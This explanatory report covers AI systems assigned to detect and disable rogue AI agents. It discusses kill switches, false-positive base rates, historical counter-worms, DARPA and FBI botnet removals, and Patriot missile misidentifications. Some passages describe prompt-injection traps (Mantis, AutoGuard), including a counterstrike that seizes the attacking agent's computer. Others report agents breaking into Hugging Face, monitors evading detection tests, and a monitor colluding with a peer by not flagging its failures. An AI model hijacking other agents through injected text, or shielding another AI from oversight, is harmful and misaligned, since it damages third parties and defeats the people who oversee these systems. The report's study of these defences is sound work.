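# AI systems assigned to detect and disable other AI systems: how to specify, oversee and test them

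## What the job involves and why it is difficult

An AI defender is an AI model or other automated system assigned to detect and disable AI systems or programs that are doing harm. It might pause them, cut off their access, delete them or attack the machines they run on. A defender's target is the system it judges hostile, rightly or wrongly. The targets that worry companies most in 2026 are agents, which are AI models that use software tools to act over many steps with little or no human direction. An agent can do harm because a criminal directs it or because it is a rogue AI, a system acting outside human control in ways that its developers and users did not intend.

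Google DeepMind set out its plans for handling rogue AI agents in June 2026. As Axios reported in *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026), the laboratory treats its own agents as possible insider threats, the security term for staff who might abuse their access. It plans to add safeguards as models become more capable, starting with evaluating what agents do, then monitoring and alerts, and at some point infrastructure that can limit an agent's access or shut it down in real time. OpenAI overhauled its response system after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Its goal, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Commercial products include Agent Kill Switch, developed by MuleSoft, part of the software firm Salesforce, and AI Kill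 Switch, which the security company CrowdStrike (2026) introduced in November.

The main reason companies give for using AI against other AI is speed. Bomey and Sabin (2026), in *The future is AI vs. AI*, reported that hackers and rogue agents now move too fast for people alone to respond, and that executives and researchers regard more AI as the surest remedy. Days earlier, Axios had revealed that researchers were investigating tens of thousands of problematic AI security incidents, when the public had heard of dozens. Several of the firms that favour this remedy also sell it, so their support for it should be treated with some caution. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, argued that the Hugging Face intrusion was a real-world test of countering rogue AI with friendly AI, and that the approach fell short. OpenAI drew a different conclusion from the same incident in *Pacing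 model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It expects models to do most security work soon, "including defending against other models".

### Detecting and disabling

The job consists of two tasks, detecting and disabling, which can succeed or fail separately. Detecting produces a judgement about a target, while disabling the target usually changes a system that somebody was relying on.

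OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build on the company's models, describes a monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions to check whether the agent is interpreting the user's instructions properly. The monitor can stop a conversation, but a flag means only that someone should look at what the agent did, not that the agent acted against instructions. The response to a flag depends on how the developer's software connects to the model. If OpenAI can recognise later requests as part of the same conversation, the system can block further execution. Otherwise, the developer can receive an alert while the agent carries on, so the same behaviour can be stopped in one application and only reported in another.

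Disabling can also fail after detection has worked. The monitor runs alongside the agent with a delay, so the agent may already have transferred the data or deleted the files when the flag appears, and stopping it does not undo that. Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026) quotes Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who made a similar point about CrowdStrike's product by calling a kill switch "an emergency brake, not a rewind button". OpenAI also warns developers that a record showing a successful block does not confirm that execution stopped.

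### The range of actions

A defender that has detected something can respond in ways that vary widely in severity. The table lists these responses from mildest to most severe.

| Action | What the defender does | Cost if the target was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Alert a person | Sends a warning while the target keeps running | Someone spends time checking |
| Slow the target | Limits its rate of work or holds back risky steps | Work arrives late |
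| Pause it | Stops it but keeps its state, so that it can resume | Work waits for a review |
| Revoke its credentials | Cancels the passwords and keys it uses to reach data and services | The owner must issue new ones, and other software that shares them may fail |
| Isolate its machine | Cuts the computer off from the network | Everything else on that computer loses its connection |
| Delete it | Erases the program and, where possible, its copies | The owner must rebuild it and may lose its work |
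| Act on someone else's machine | Enters or attacks a computer that the defender's operator does not control | An outsider suffers damage and may retaliate |

Slowing a target, revoking its credentials and isolating its machine are all forms of containment, which limits what the target can reach or do without destroying it. A pause is the standard example of a reversible action, which people can undo quickly and with little harm if it was a mistake. Real systems fit these categories loosely. OpenAI gives developers no general way to resume a conversation that its monitor has stopped, so for them the stop is closer to a termination than a pause. CrowdStrike's switch combines several rows of the table, since it terminates an agent where it runs, blocks it from launching again and cuts off its access to the company's network.

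How widely an action applies matters as much as how severe it is. An operator of MuleSoft's product can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. Mistakenly pausing a whole account could easily do more damage than deleting one agent.

Shutting a system down completely, the most severe option, is also less dependable than it sounds. A powerful AI system runs across many computers, and as Axios put it, there is no single plug to pull. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced AI chips be built to run only with a valid licence, so that withholding the licence would deprive a target of computing power. This would work on machines in other people's hands without breaking into them, but the countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate so that every advanced chip carried the mechanism. The shutdown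 products now on sale work only inside the systems of the customers who install them.

### Who makes the decision

A defender can operate under three levels of human oversight. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action beforehand. With a human on the loop, the defender acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, nobody reviews the action.

An authorised administrator has to trigger CrowdStrike's switch. OpenAI's procedure for its own research systems also relies on people, but they are expected to stop the activity when in doubt. Automated alerts page the safety, security and research teams, which OpenAI expects to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This procedure is a step towards more automatic shutdown. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI told two members of Congress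 in September that its engineers were building automated shutdown capabilities.

OpenAI already goes further for outside developers by letting its monitor stop a conversation without prior approval. It asks developers to have a responsible person examine the agent's work afterwards. One company can therefore involve people in one kind of shutdown and let another proceed without them, and a rule that suits a brief pause may not suit a deletion.

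### Four difficulties

A false positive is a harmless system that the defender has judged hostile. Harmless and hostile systems are often hard to tell apart. Google DeepMind analysed a million tasks by coding agents and, according to Axios, found that most of the incidents it flagged came from agents that misunderstood instructions or pursued a goal too aggressively. An agent that is about to delete the wrong files needs to be stopped, but a defender that treated it as hostile would do needless harm.

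A defender fast enough to stop an AI agent may also be too fast for anyone to check. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes agents that interact at machine speed, often with limited human oversight. Waiting for a person to check an action gives the target more time, but if the defender acts at once, any mistake takes effect immediately.

Escalation occurs when a defensive act provokes a larger response from the target's owner or a third party. The danger grows when attribution fails, meaning the defender's operators cannot work out who built, runs or directs the target. Csernatoni and Pawlak note that about 17,000 people were behind more than 1.5 million agent accounts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Someone who saw only an account's behaviour would have had little idea whose it was.

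Collusion means the defender and its target act together against the people who gave the defender its job. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Axios that if a monitoring model protects its peer by not flagging failures, "the entire oversight architecture breaks".

### Why most alarms can be false

Of the four, false positives are the easiest to put numbers on, and the numbers are worse than most people expect. Suppose that a company runs one million agent sessions a day and that 10 of them are hostile. The base rate, the share of all sessions that really are hostile, is then 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that the company's detector catches 99% of hostile sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. A day's alarms look like this:

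- Hostile sessions flagged: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- Harmless sessions flagged: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- All alarms: about 1,010

The detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is 9.9 ÷ 1,009.9, or about 1%. The other 99% of alarms flag harmless sessions, even though the detector correctly classifies 99.9% of sessions.

The general formula is a case of Bayes' theorem, the rule for getting from "how often does a hostile session raise an alarm?" to "how often does an alarm mean a hostile session?". Write *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-positive rate. Then:

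precision = (*b* × *d*) ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Because *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless *f* is also tiny. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% leaves the precision at about 1%. For at least half the alarms to be correct, there can be no more false alarms than true ones, so 999,990 × *f* can be at most 9.9. This limits *f* to about 1 in 100,000, one hundredth of the rate in the example.

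| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 91% |

Security researchers have long known that when intrusions are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small computer installation that produces a million log records and suffers two intrusions a day, with each intrusion leaving traces in about ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, but only about 2% would be real at a rate of 1 in 1,000.

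Axelsson was also concerned about how people respond to false alarms. He found no experiments on this in computer security, so he drew on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which suggested that most people would stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false. This matters for human review, because a reviewer who has dismissed ninety-nine false alarms is likely to dismiss the next one even if it is real. Review also takes a lot of labor. If checking one alarm takes ten minutes, the 1,010 daily alarms in the example would occupy 21 people for eight-hour shifts, and they would find about ten hostile sessions.

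The assumed detection rate of 99% is also generous. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. Half of the attacks escaped detection every time, and the monitoring caught only 8 of the 40 reliably, according to Axios. The attacks were specially designed, so the results probably understate how well the monitoring would do against clumsier ones. But a detection rate of 50% in the example would let five hostile sessions through each day and halve the already very low precision.

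IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations raised alerts of moderate severity, and no real conversation reached the highest level. That is fewer than one alert for every 10,000 runs, counting true and false alerts together, so a false-positive rate near the one the example requires is plausible. The precision is harder to judge, because many of the alerts came from OpenAI's own deliberate tests and nobody knows how many runs were hostile. The monitor flagged every case that employees reported separately, but employees presumably report the cases that are easy to notice.

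Checking in stages can lower the false-positive rate. OpenAI runs lightweight detectors on a model's internal activity at every step of its output and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators that are slower and use more computing power. In the example, a second check with the same error rates as the first would cut the thousand false alarms to about one and keep nearly all the true ones, raising precision to 91%. That assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both mistake an odd but innocent session for a hostile one, the second adds little, and two similar models may well make the same mistakes. Staging also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much as running the monitored models.

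The base rate can also change. If an outbreak made 10,000 of the million sessions hostile, the original detector, unchanged, would raise 9,900 true alarms and 990 false ones, a precision of 91%. An alarm therefore deserves much more trust during an outbreak than on a quiet day, provided that someone can tell whether an outbreak is under way.

The precision a defender needs depends on how it responds to alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma for ordinary security software, where acting on every signal is costly but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The paper proposes policies that set how long to wait before responding. The severity of the response can also be adjusted. At a precision of 1%, acting on every alarm is worthwhile only if stopping a hostile session prevents about a hundred times as much harm as stopping a harmless one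 causes. A pause of a few minutes could plausibly meet that test. Deletion would be much less likely to meet it, since it would destroy the work of about a thousand harmless sessions every day.

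## Programs released to disable other programs, from Welchia to traps for AI agents

Acting on someone else's machine is the most severe response open to a defender, and people tried it long before AI agents existed, using simple programs that followed a fixed routine. Their failures are still relevant because many came from changing computers whose owners had not agreed and whose circumstances the programmers could not know.

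### Welchia and the question of consent

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. In August 2003 a worm named Blaster spread among Windows computers through a flaw for which Microsoft had already issued a patch. About a week later someone released Welchia, also known as Nachi, a worm that used the same flaw. It deleted any copy of Blaster it found, tried to install Microsoft's patch, and then looked for more machines to fix. According to eWeek's *Security Experts Decry Good Worm*, Welchia would remove itself in 2004.

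Welchia did a great deal of damage even though it had a specific target, a genuine remedy and an expiry date. Most of the damage came from the network traffic it generated. The worm scanned constantly for new hosts, and Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* described how company networks collapsed when too many of their PCs downloaded the patch at once. Air Canada had to check in passengers by hand, and in Kentucky the worm disrupted state computers that handled vehicle registration, Medicaid and food stamps, as CBS News reported in *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl*.

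Welchia hit the US Navy especially hard, bringing web services on 50,000 PCs almost to a standstill, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). Nextgov's *Virus worms into NMCI* (2003) describes it as the first outside attack to succeed against the Navy's new internal network. In *Re*, a post to a security mailing list, the computer scientist Nicholas Weaver (2003) called the Navy's outage "the final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms.

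Blaster had never got into that network because the Navy's antivirus software detected it, but the software could not yet detect Welchia. The Navy was testing Microsoft's patch, because earlier patches had caused problems, and was about to install it when Welchia arrived. The worm meant to remove Blaster therefore caused an outage that Blaster had not. Captain Chris Christopher, one of the officials responsible for the network, concluded that the Navy should have patched two days earlier. He was probably right, but that does little to justify releasing Welchia.

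Schneier (2008), a security expert, argued in *Benevolent Worms* that better programming would not solve the problem with such worms. Good software distribution lets people choose options, adapts to each machine, is easy to stop or reverse, and leaves a clear record of what is installed where. A worm spreads best when it does none of this, so adding these features to improve patch delivery would make it spread less effectively. Schneier considered the lack of consent the basic fault, and thought a helpful payload did not make up for it.

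Some of Schneier's readers disagreed. One argued that a benevolent worm reaches only machines that a malicious worm would have reached anyway, so their owners are no worse off. But Welchia reached Navy computers that had the flaw and were safe from Blaster. Another compared a vulnerable computer to a burning house, whose owner has no right to turn away the fire brigade. This argument is stronger, because infected computers do attack other people's. But a fire brigade is a public body that must answer for what it breaks, and Welchia's author was anonymous.

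It is unclear whether Welchia's author meant well. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *Power Outage Impact*, a bulletin from a group that tracks attacks, rated Welchia's impact as worse than Blaster's. It warned that Welchia installed a back door, a hidden way for someone to return later, and suggested that Welchia might be removing Blaster only to protect itself, as other malicious programs do. An owner who found Welchia on a computer had no good way to tell whether it was meant to help or was a rival attack.

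### BrickerBot

By 2016 many of the vulnerable machines were cameras and home routers with weak passwords. Malware called Mirai hijacked such devices and joined them into a botnet, a network of machines under remote control. Attackers used it to launch some of the largest traffic-flooding attacks seen until then. Two other programs, Wifatch and Hajime, also broke into insecure devices, apparently to protect them.

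BrickerBot logged in to poorly secured devices, corrupted their storage, deleted their files and disconnected them from the internet. This kept the devices out of botnets but usually made them unusable. The security company Radware discovered BrickerBot in April 2017, when it attacked a decoy device 1,895 times in four days. The program's author retired it in December 2017.

BrickerBot chose its targets by whether it could log in to them, a test that is easy to get right. But an insecure device is not necessarily hostile. Owners lost working cameras because a stranger might later have misused them, and BrickerBot could not reliably detect whether a device was monitoring a garden or a hospital ward before wrecking it. Mirai was often less harmful to owners, because restarting a device normally removed the malware, at least until the next infection.

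### A military attempt to do it safely

In 2017 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, began Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyber-adversary Systems (HACCS), a programme to remove botnets from other people's networks without this kind of damage. The programme's manager, Keromytis (2017), listed Welchia and Hajime as examples of an approach that was feasible in principle but "unreliable and unsafe".

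DARPA's call for proposals, *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyber-adversary Systems (HACCS)* (2017), explains that most botnet machines sit in neutral networks, which belong neither to the attacker nor to the victim, and that cleaning them one at a time takes too long. DARPA therefore wanted a remedy that would work even if the owners did not know about the infection and took no part in removing it. The programme did not require the owners' consent from the start, and its effort went into safety.

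The plan was for one group of researchers to build tools that would find infected networks from outside and identify the devices and software on them. Another group would turn publicly known software flaws into ways of entering those networks without disrupting them. Autonomous agents would then go in, find their way to the infected devices, and neutralise the malicious software or block its communications. A separate team would put the parts together and play the attacker in tests. DARPA set goals for three phases of 16 months each:

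| Goal | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of internet addresses surveyed | 5% | 25% | 80% |
| Accuracy in detecting botnets and identifying networks | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Simulated network layouts for testing the agents | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of the agents' code verified | 30% | 75% | 95% |
| Rules of operation | No goal | Formally specified | Formally verified |

The rules of operation were to limit where an agent could go and when it had to stop. An agent had to shut itself down cleanly when it had finished or found that the network had no botnet. The method of entry had to be harmless even if the survey had misidentified a device. Keromytis told applicants to minimize side effects and measure any they could not avoid, and said that an agent could stay in a network only for a limited time. The programme's scope included networks that run critical infrastructure,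 such as the electrical grid, and the rules would determine whether and how an agent could act there.

These requirements are far stricter than any applied to Welchia. Formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, is a good way to make sure that an agent obeys its rules, but it cannot show that the rules are wise or that the survey has picked the right network.

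DARPA's accuracy goal could be met even if most of the networks the agent entered were clean. DARPA did not split the goal into a detection rate and a false-positive rate, but suppose it meant that 95% of infected networks would be flagged and 5% of clean ones wrongly flagged, and that 1% of all networks were infected. Out of 100,000 networks, the survey would correctly flag 950 and wrongly flag 4,950. Its precision would be about 16%, so about five in six entries would be into clean networks. The agent's check after entering should prevent most of the harm, but it would already have broken into the computers of someone who had no infection.

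DARPA received 30 offers and, according to ExecutiveBiz, awarded $8.7 million to the company Systems Technology and Research and $7.5 million to Arizona State University. Another $7.9 million went to Kudu Dynamics, as Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in *Kudu Dynamics joins DARPA trusted computing project to devise cyber security*. The work was planned to last four years from April 2018, and Janes (2020) reported that HACCS was still a DARPA focus in the summer of 2020. There seems to be no public account of how the programme ended or whether anyone used its agents outside exercises. Keromytis had said that the technology would go to partners with the legal authority to use it, and that doctrine and law were outside the programme's technical scope.

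### Removal with a court's permission

Law enforcement agencies have removed malicious software from thousands of private computers with a judge's approval, without first asking the owners. US federal rules let one judge authorise remote searches of hacked computers in five or more judicial districts, so the FBI does not need a separate warrant for each machine. This partly answers the reader who brought up the fire brigade and thought due process for every insecure computer would take far too much work.

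Emotet was a botnet that delivered other malicious software, including ransomware. An infection in 2017 cost one North Carolina school district more than $1.4 million. In early 2021, police outside the United States gained access to some of the servers that controlled Emotet and replaced a file that infected computers downloaded as a routine update. *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (Newman, 2021), submitted to a North Carolina court on the FBI's behalf, describes the effect. The new file changed the malware's encryption keys and list of servers so that the criminals could no longer reach the computers. In the terms used for AI defenders, this was containment rather than deletion. The file did not remove ransomware or anything else that Emotet had already installed.

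In its August 2023 operation against the Qakbot botnet, the FBI made infected computers download a program that uninstalled the malware. An operation that ended in January 2025 also deleted a variant of PlugX, malware that lets hackers control a computer and steal its files. The FBI attributed this variant to a group working for the Chinese government. French police had gained access to the server that controlled it.

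The Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* is the sworn statement that the FBI gave to a judge in Pennsylvania in December 2024. It can be read as a specification for a defender:

| Question | The FBI's answer |
|---|---|
| Which machines? | Computers in the United States with one variant of PlugX, which give themselves away by contacting its control server and answering a request for their address |
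| Which command? | The malware's own self-delete command, which stops it and removes its files, start-up settings and folder |
| What prior testing? | The FBI had tested the command and confirmed that it did not affect legitimate files or functions and did not send out any of the computer's content |
| For how long? | 14 days, at any hour, after which the FBI would need another warrant |
| What notice to owners? | None until January 11, 2025, then messages through internet providers, with a copy of the warrant, and public notices on government websites |
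| What was forbidden? | Copying content from the computers, or changing their systems, files or software beyond the listed steps |

The best part of this design is how it chooses machines. An ordinary clean computer has no reason to contact the PlugX server, and even if one did, the command would do nothing, because it works only through the malware. False positives are therefore rare and nearly harmless, which makes this method much better than surveying the internet from outside with 95% accuracy.

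This method would be too slow against a fast-moving AI agent, because a computer receives the command only if it is switched on and contacts the server. Newman told the court that more than 45,000 computers in the United States appeared to be infected with Emotet, but only about 2,000 had picked up the replacement file after three and a half weeks. The PlugX operation took nine warrants and more than four months to clean about 4,258 computers, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation*.

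The FBI asked to delay notice because publicity might have prompted the hackers to change the malware before the work was done. Owners therefore could not refuse, and the judge's approval took the place of their consent. The affidavit has other gaps as a specification. It contains no procedure for repairing a computer that the command damages, and it sets no number of failures at which the FBI would have to stop. The listed steps also do not clean USB devices, through which this variant spreads, so a computer could presumably be reinfected.

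A judge could review the PlugX command in advance because it does the same few things on every machine. A HACCS-style agent would choose its own route through a network that nobody had mapped, so a court could approve only its rules. Checking whether those rules are adequate is much harder than reading a list of deletions. The FBI also sent the PlugX command only to computers in the United States, which avoided the law on what one state may do to machines in another. Self-spreading "digital vermin", proposed as a way to hunt rogue AI, would raise both problems.

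### Traps for visiting AI agents

A defender can avoid touching other people's machines by waiting for the target to come to it. AI agents are easier to trap than older programs because they read whatever a website or server sends them and may treat it as instructions. Planting text that redirects an agent is called prompt injection. Criminals use it to hijack other people's agents, and some researchers have used it for defence.

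Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, built a trap for AI agents called Mantis. It runs fake services alongside the real ones and makes the fakes look easy to break into. When a visitor exploits one, Mantis treats this as a sign of hostile intent and adds text to its replies that an AI agent will read but a person normally won't see. In a "tarpit", the text leads the agent into an endless set of fake folders, which wastes its time and runs up its operator's bill. In a "counterstrike", the text gets the agent to run a command that gives the defender control of the computer the agent is running on.

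Pasquini and colleagues tested Mantis against three publicly available attack agents, which ran mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents attacked three practice machines with simple weaknesses, ten times for each combination of settings. Without Mantis, the best agent broke in more than 90% of the time. With Mantis, attackers succeeded in less than 3% of runs, and Mantis sabotaged them in the intended way in about 95%. The simple weaknesses made the test harder for Mantis, because an agent could find them quickly. When Mantis failed, it was usually because the agent had failed to exploit the decoy and moved on to a real service.

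The models in those tests are now two years old, and the attackers did not know about the trap. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could tell their agents to avoid known decoys or filter out the planted text. Running the agent in a sealed-off environment would also limit the counterstrike. The researchers hope Mantis will at least force attackers to put a person back in charge, which would make large automated campaigns slower and more expensive.

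*AI Kill Switch for malicious web-based LLM agent* (Lee and Park, 2025) introduced AutoGuard, which is meant to let ordinary websites stop agents that come to do harm, for example by collecting personal data or looking for security holes. The site's operator adds page text that leads the agent to conclude that its task is illegitimate and to stop. An automated search finds the wording by having one AI model propose texts and another score how well they stop a set of test agents. The system then picks the text that works best across many models and kinds of attack.

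In a larger follow-up, *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2025) compared AutoGuard with three alternatives: a handwritten order to stop, a legal warning that cites computer-crime laws, and a string of characters optimised by computer to trigger a refusal. They gave agents 550 malicious requests and placed the text on the second page that each agent visited. Among runs in which the agent did not refuse before seeing the text, AutoGuard stopped 47% on average, the handwritten order 46%, the legal warning 23% and the optimised string 4%. AutoGuard's best result was 98%, against an agent that used Grok-4.3 and could process images.

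The results behind these averages varied widely between agents. Across all four texts, the average was 46% for agents running on GPT-5.2 but only 9% for those on Gemma 4, an open model from Google. When the attacker had told the agent in advance to ignore such messages, AutoGuard's average fell to 16%. A model stripped of its safety training still stopped for AutoGuard 39% of the time, but almost never for the legal warning. The study also ensured that every agent saw the text. In practice, an agent might never open the page or might drop the text while processing it, and a program that does not use a language model would not be affected.

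Mantis and AutoGuard both exploit a weakness that AI developers are trying to remove because it also lets criminals hijack harmless agents. These defences will stop working if the developers succeed. Otherwise, they will work best against ordinary commercial models and worst against attackers who have prepared for them.

The effect on harmless visitors is a bigger problem still. Lee and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 agents 250 legitimate tasks on pages with the same four texts:

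| Text on the page | Malicious runs stopped at once | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 79% |
| Handwritten order | 53% | 1% |
| AutoGuard | 50% | 22% |
| Legal warning | 32% | 2% |
| Optimised string | 6% | 48% |

AutoGuard is the most selective of the effective texts, but it still makes most legitimate tasks fail. Suppose 1,000 agents visit a site each day and ten are malicious. At these rates, AutoGuard would immediately stop about five of the ten, and it would make about 560 of the other 990 fail at tasks they would otherwise have completed. Lee and colleagues suggest putting the text only on sensitive pages, such as payment forms and account settings. That would reduce the harm, although a customer's own shopping agent may also need to use those pages. Lee and colleagues regard the text as a stopgap until websites have an authenticated channel for telling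 agents what they may do.

### When stopping a visitor becomes an attack on its owner

A site's operator is generally free to turn visitors away, and a page that asks agents to leave is similar to a sign on a door. The agent's task goes unfinished, but its owner's computer still works. Hidden text is less like a sign because the owner may never learn why the agent gave up, so a visible notice would be fairer.

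The Mantis tarpit is less clearly acceptable because it is meant to cost the visitor's operator money, even though everything happens on the defender's own machine. How acceptable it is depends on how sure the defender is that the visitor was hostile, and the evidence varies. One decoy responds when a visitor breaks through a login page, which is hard to do innocently. Another responds when a visitor logs in anonymously to a file server that permits it, which a research tool that catalogues public servers might also do.

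The counterstrike clearly goes too far, since it takes control of someone else's computer as a worm does. The US law that the FBI invoked against the PlugX hackers forbids sending a command that intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. Damage includes corrupting data or software and making a system less available to its users. A private company that used the counterstrike would take a serious legal risk, which is partly why Pasquini and colleagues confined their experiments to isolated machines. The definition is broad enough that someone might even try to apply it to text that halts an agent, although the site's operator could reply that the agent came to the page by itself.

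A defender who is certain that the agent is hostile may still be wrong about whose computer it is running on. The criminals behind Emotet routed their traffic through web servers they had hacked, whose owners typically did not know. An attacker could run an AI agent on such a server too. The counterstrike would then give the defender control of another victim's computer.

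## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq in 2003 and the rules for autonomous weapons

Air-defence crews worked with fast automated weapons and uncertain targets long before AI agents existed, and military investigators have examined some of their mistakes in detail. The US Army's Patriot system uses a computer to classify objects in the sky and can fire at them with little human involvement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries intercepted Iraqi missiles very effectively, but they also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

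### How a battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station for the crew. The computer classifies each object by how it flies and other characteristics. The battery can also send a coded radio signal to which a friendly aircraft should reply automatically, a check called identification friend or foe (IFF).

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on Hawley's more than 35 years of work on the Patriot system as an engineering psychologist and describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it (human in the loop). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (human on the loop). Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

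Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are easier to make. The Army originally advised against using automatic mode, but changed its guidance with the Gulf War of 1991 because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage every step of an interception.

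### The Tornado

Early on March 23, 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on its display that indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains the mistake. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The RAF's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was likely to use.

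IFF should have identified the aircraft as friendly. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted version, was working, but the Tornado did not reply. The board concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked the equipment before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code called Mode 1, but the battery did not have the Mode 1 codes loaded. A power failure might have disabled both modes, although the board thought the missing codes had made the accident more likely.

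The crew had about one minute to decide. They could see the symbol and the lack of a reply, but they knew little about other aircraft nearby. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that if they had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they fired, killing both airmen.

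US Central Command found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board also accepted that the Patriot crew had followed the rules, but listed those rules among the causes of the accident.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The launchers could not fire until someone returned them to ready status, but this precaution failed on April 2.

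Two Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier when a Patriot battery mistook one of them for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The battery notified a command centre, which labelled the track a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery itself. Central Command's summary described the operators as "increasingly confident" because their reports agreed. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

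The agreement between the two radars was much weaker evidence than it seemed. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, explains that Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks, known as ghost tracks. The second radar may therefore have helped cause the error it appeared to confirm.

Hawley gives a different account of the order. He writes that the officer in charge at the command centre told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found the F/A-18. If Hawley is right, the officer made a decision before the launch but did not understand what it would do.

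Between the two shootings, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook it for an enemy radar and fired a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, a television reporter with the unit later recalled that everyone had thought they were under Iraqi mortar fire. In this small example of escalation, a defender provoked an attack just by aiming at the wrong target.

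### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected; eight of the interceptions succeeded and the ninth probably did. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, which the board expressed as 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

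These figures give a real example of the base-rate problem. Patriot engaged eleven targets, nine of them hostile, so its precision was 9 ÷ 11, or about 82%. It shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights. That rate understates its accuracy, because about 60 batteries could each observe many flights, and the board estimated the possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions. The rate of wrongful engagements per sighting was therefore around one in a million or lower, which would be excellent for most detectors.

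The 82% also combines two very different kinds of alarm, those for ballistic missiles and those for anti-radiation missiles. All nine genuine targets were ballistic missiles. The Tornado was the only one of the eleven targets classified as an anti-radiation missile, so the one time a crew fired on that classification, it was wrong. A single case cannot establish an error rate, but it supports the British board's complaint about the criteria. If Iraq had few or no anti-radiation missiles, nearly all alarms of this kind would be false, however good the radar.

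A missing IFF reply is weak evidence for the same reason. If 5% of friendly flights failed to answer, there would be 2,050 silent friendly flights and nine silent missiles, so a silent object would be friendly about 228 times out of 229 if the crew knew nothing else about it. Patriot did much better because its radar also showed how each object was flying. But the Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

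The board thought that Patriot's largely automatic procedures would suit a heavy missile attack. If Iraq had launched 900 missiles, for example, and Patriot had intercepted them all while making the same two mistakes, its precision would have been 99.8%. The Army had prepared its crews for something like that, but almost everything in the sky during the actual war was friendly.

### Why the crews believed the computer

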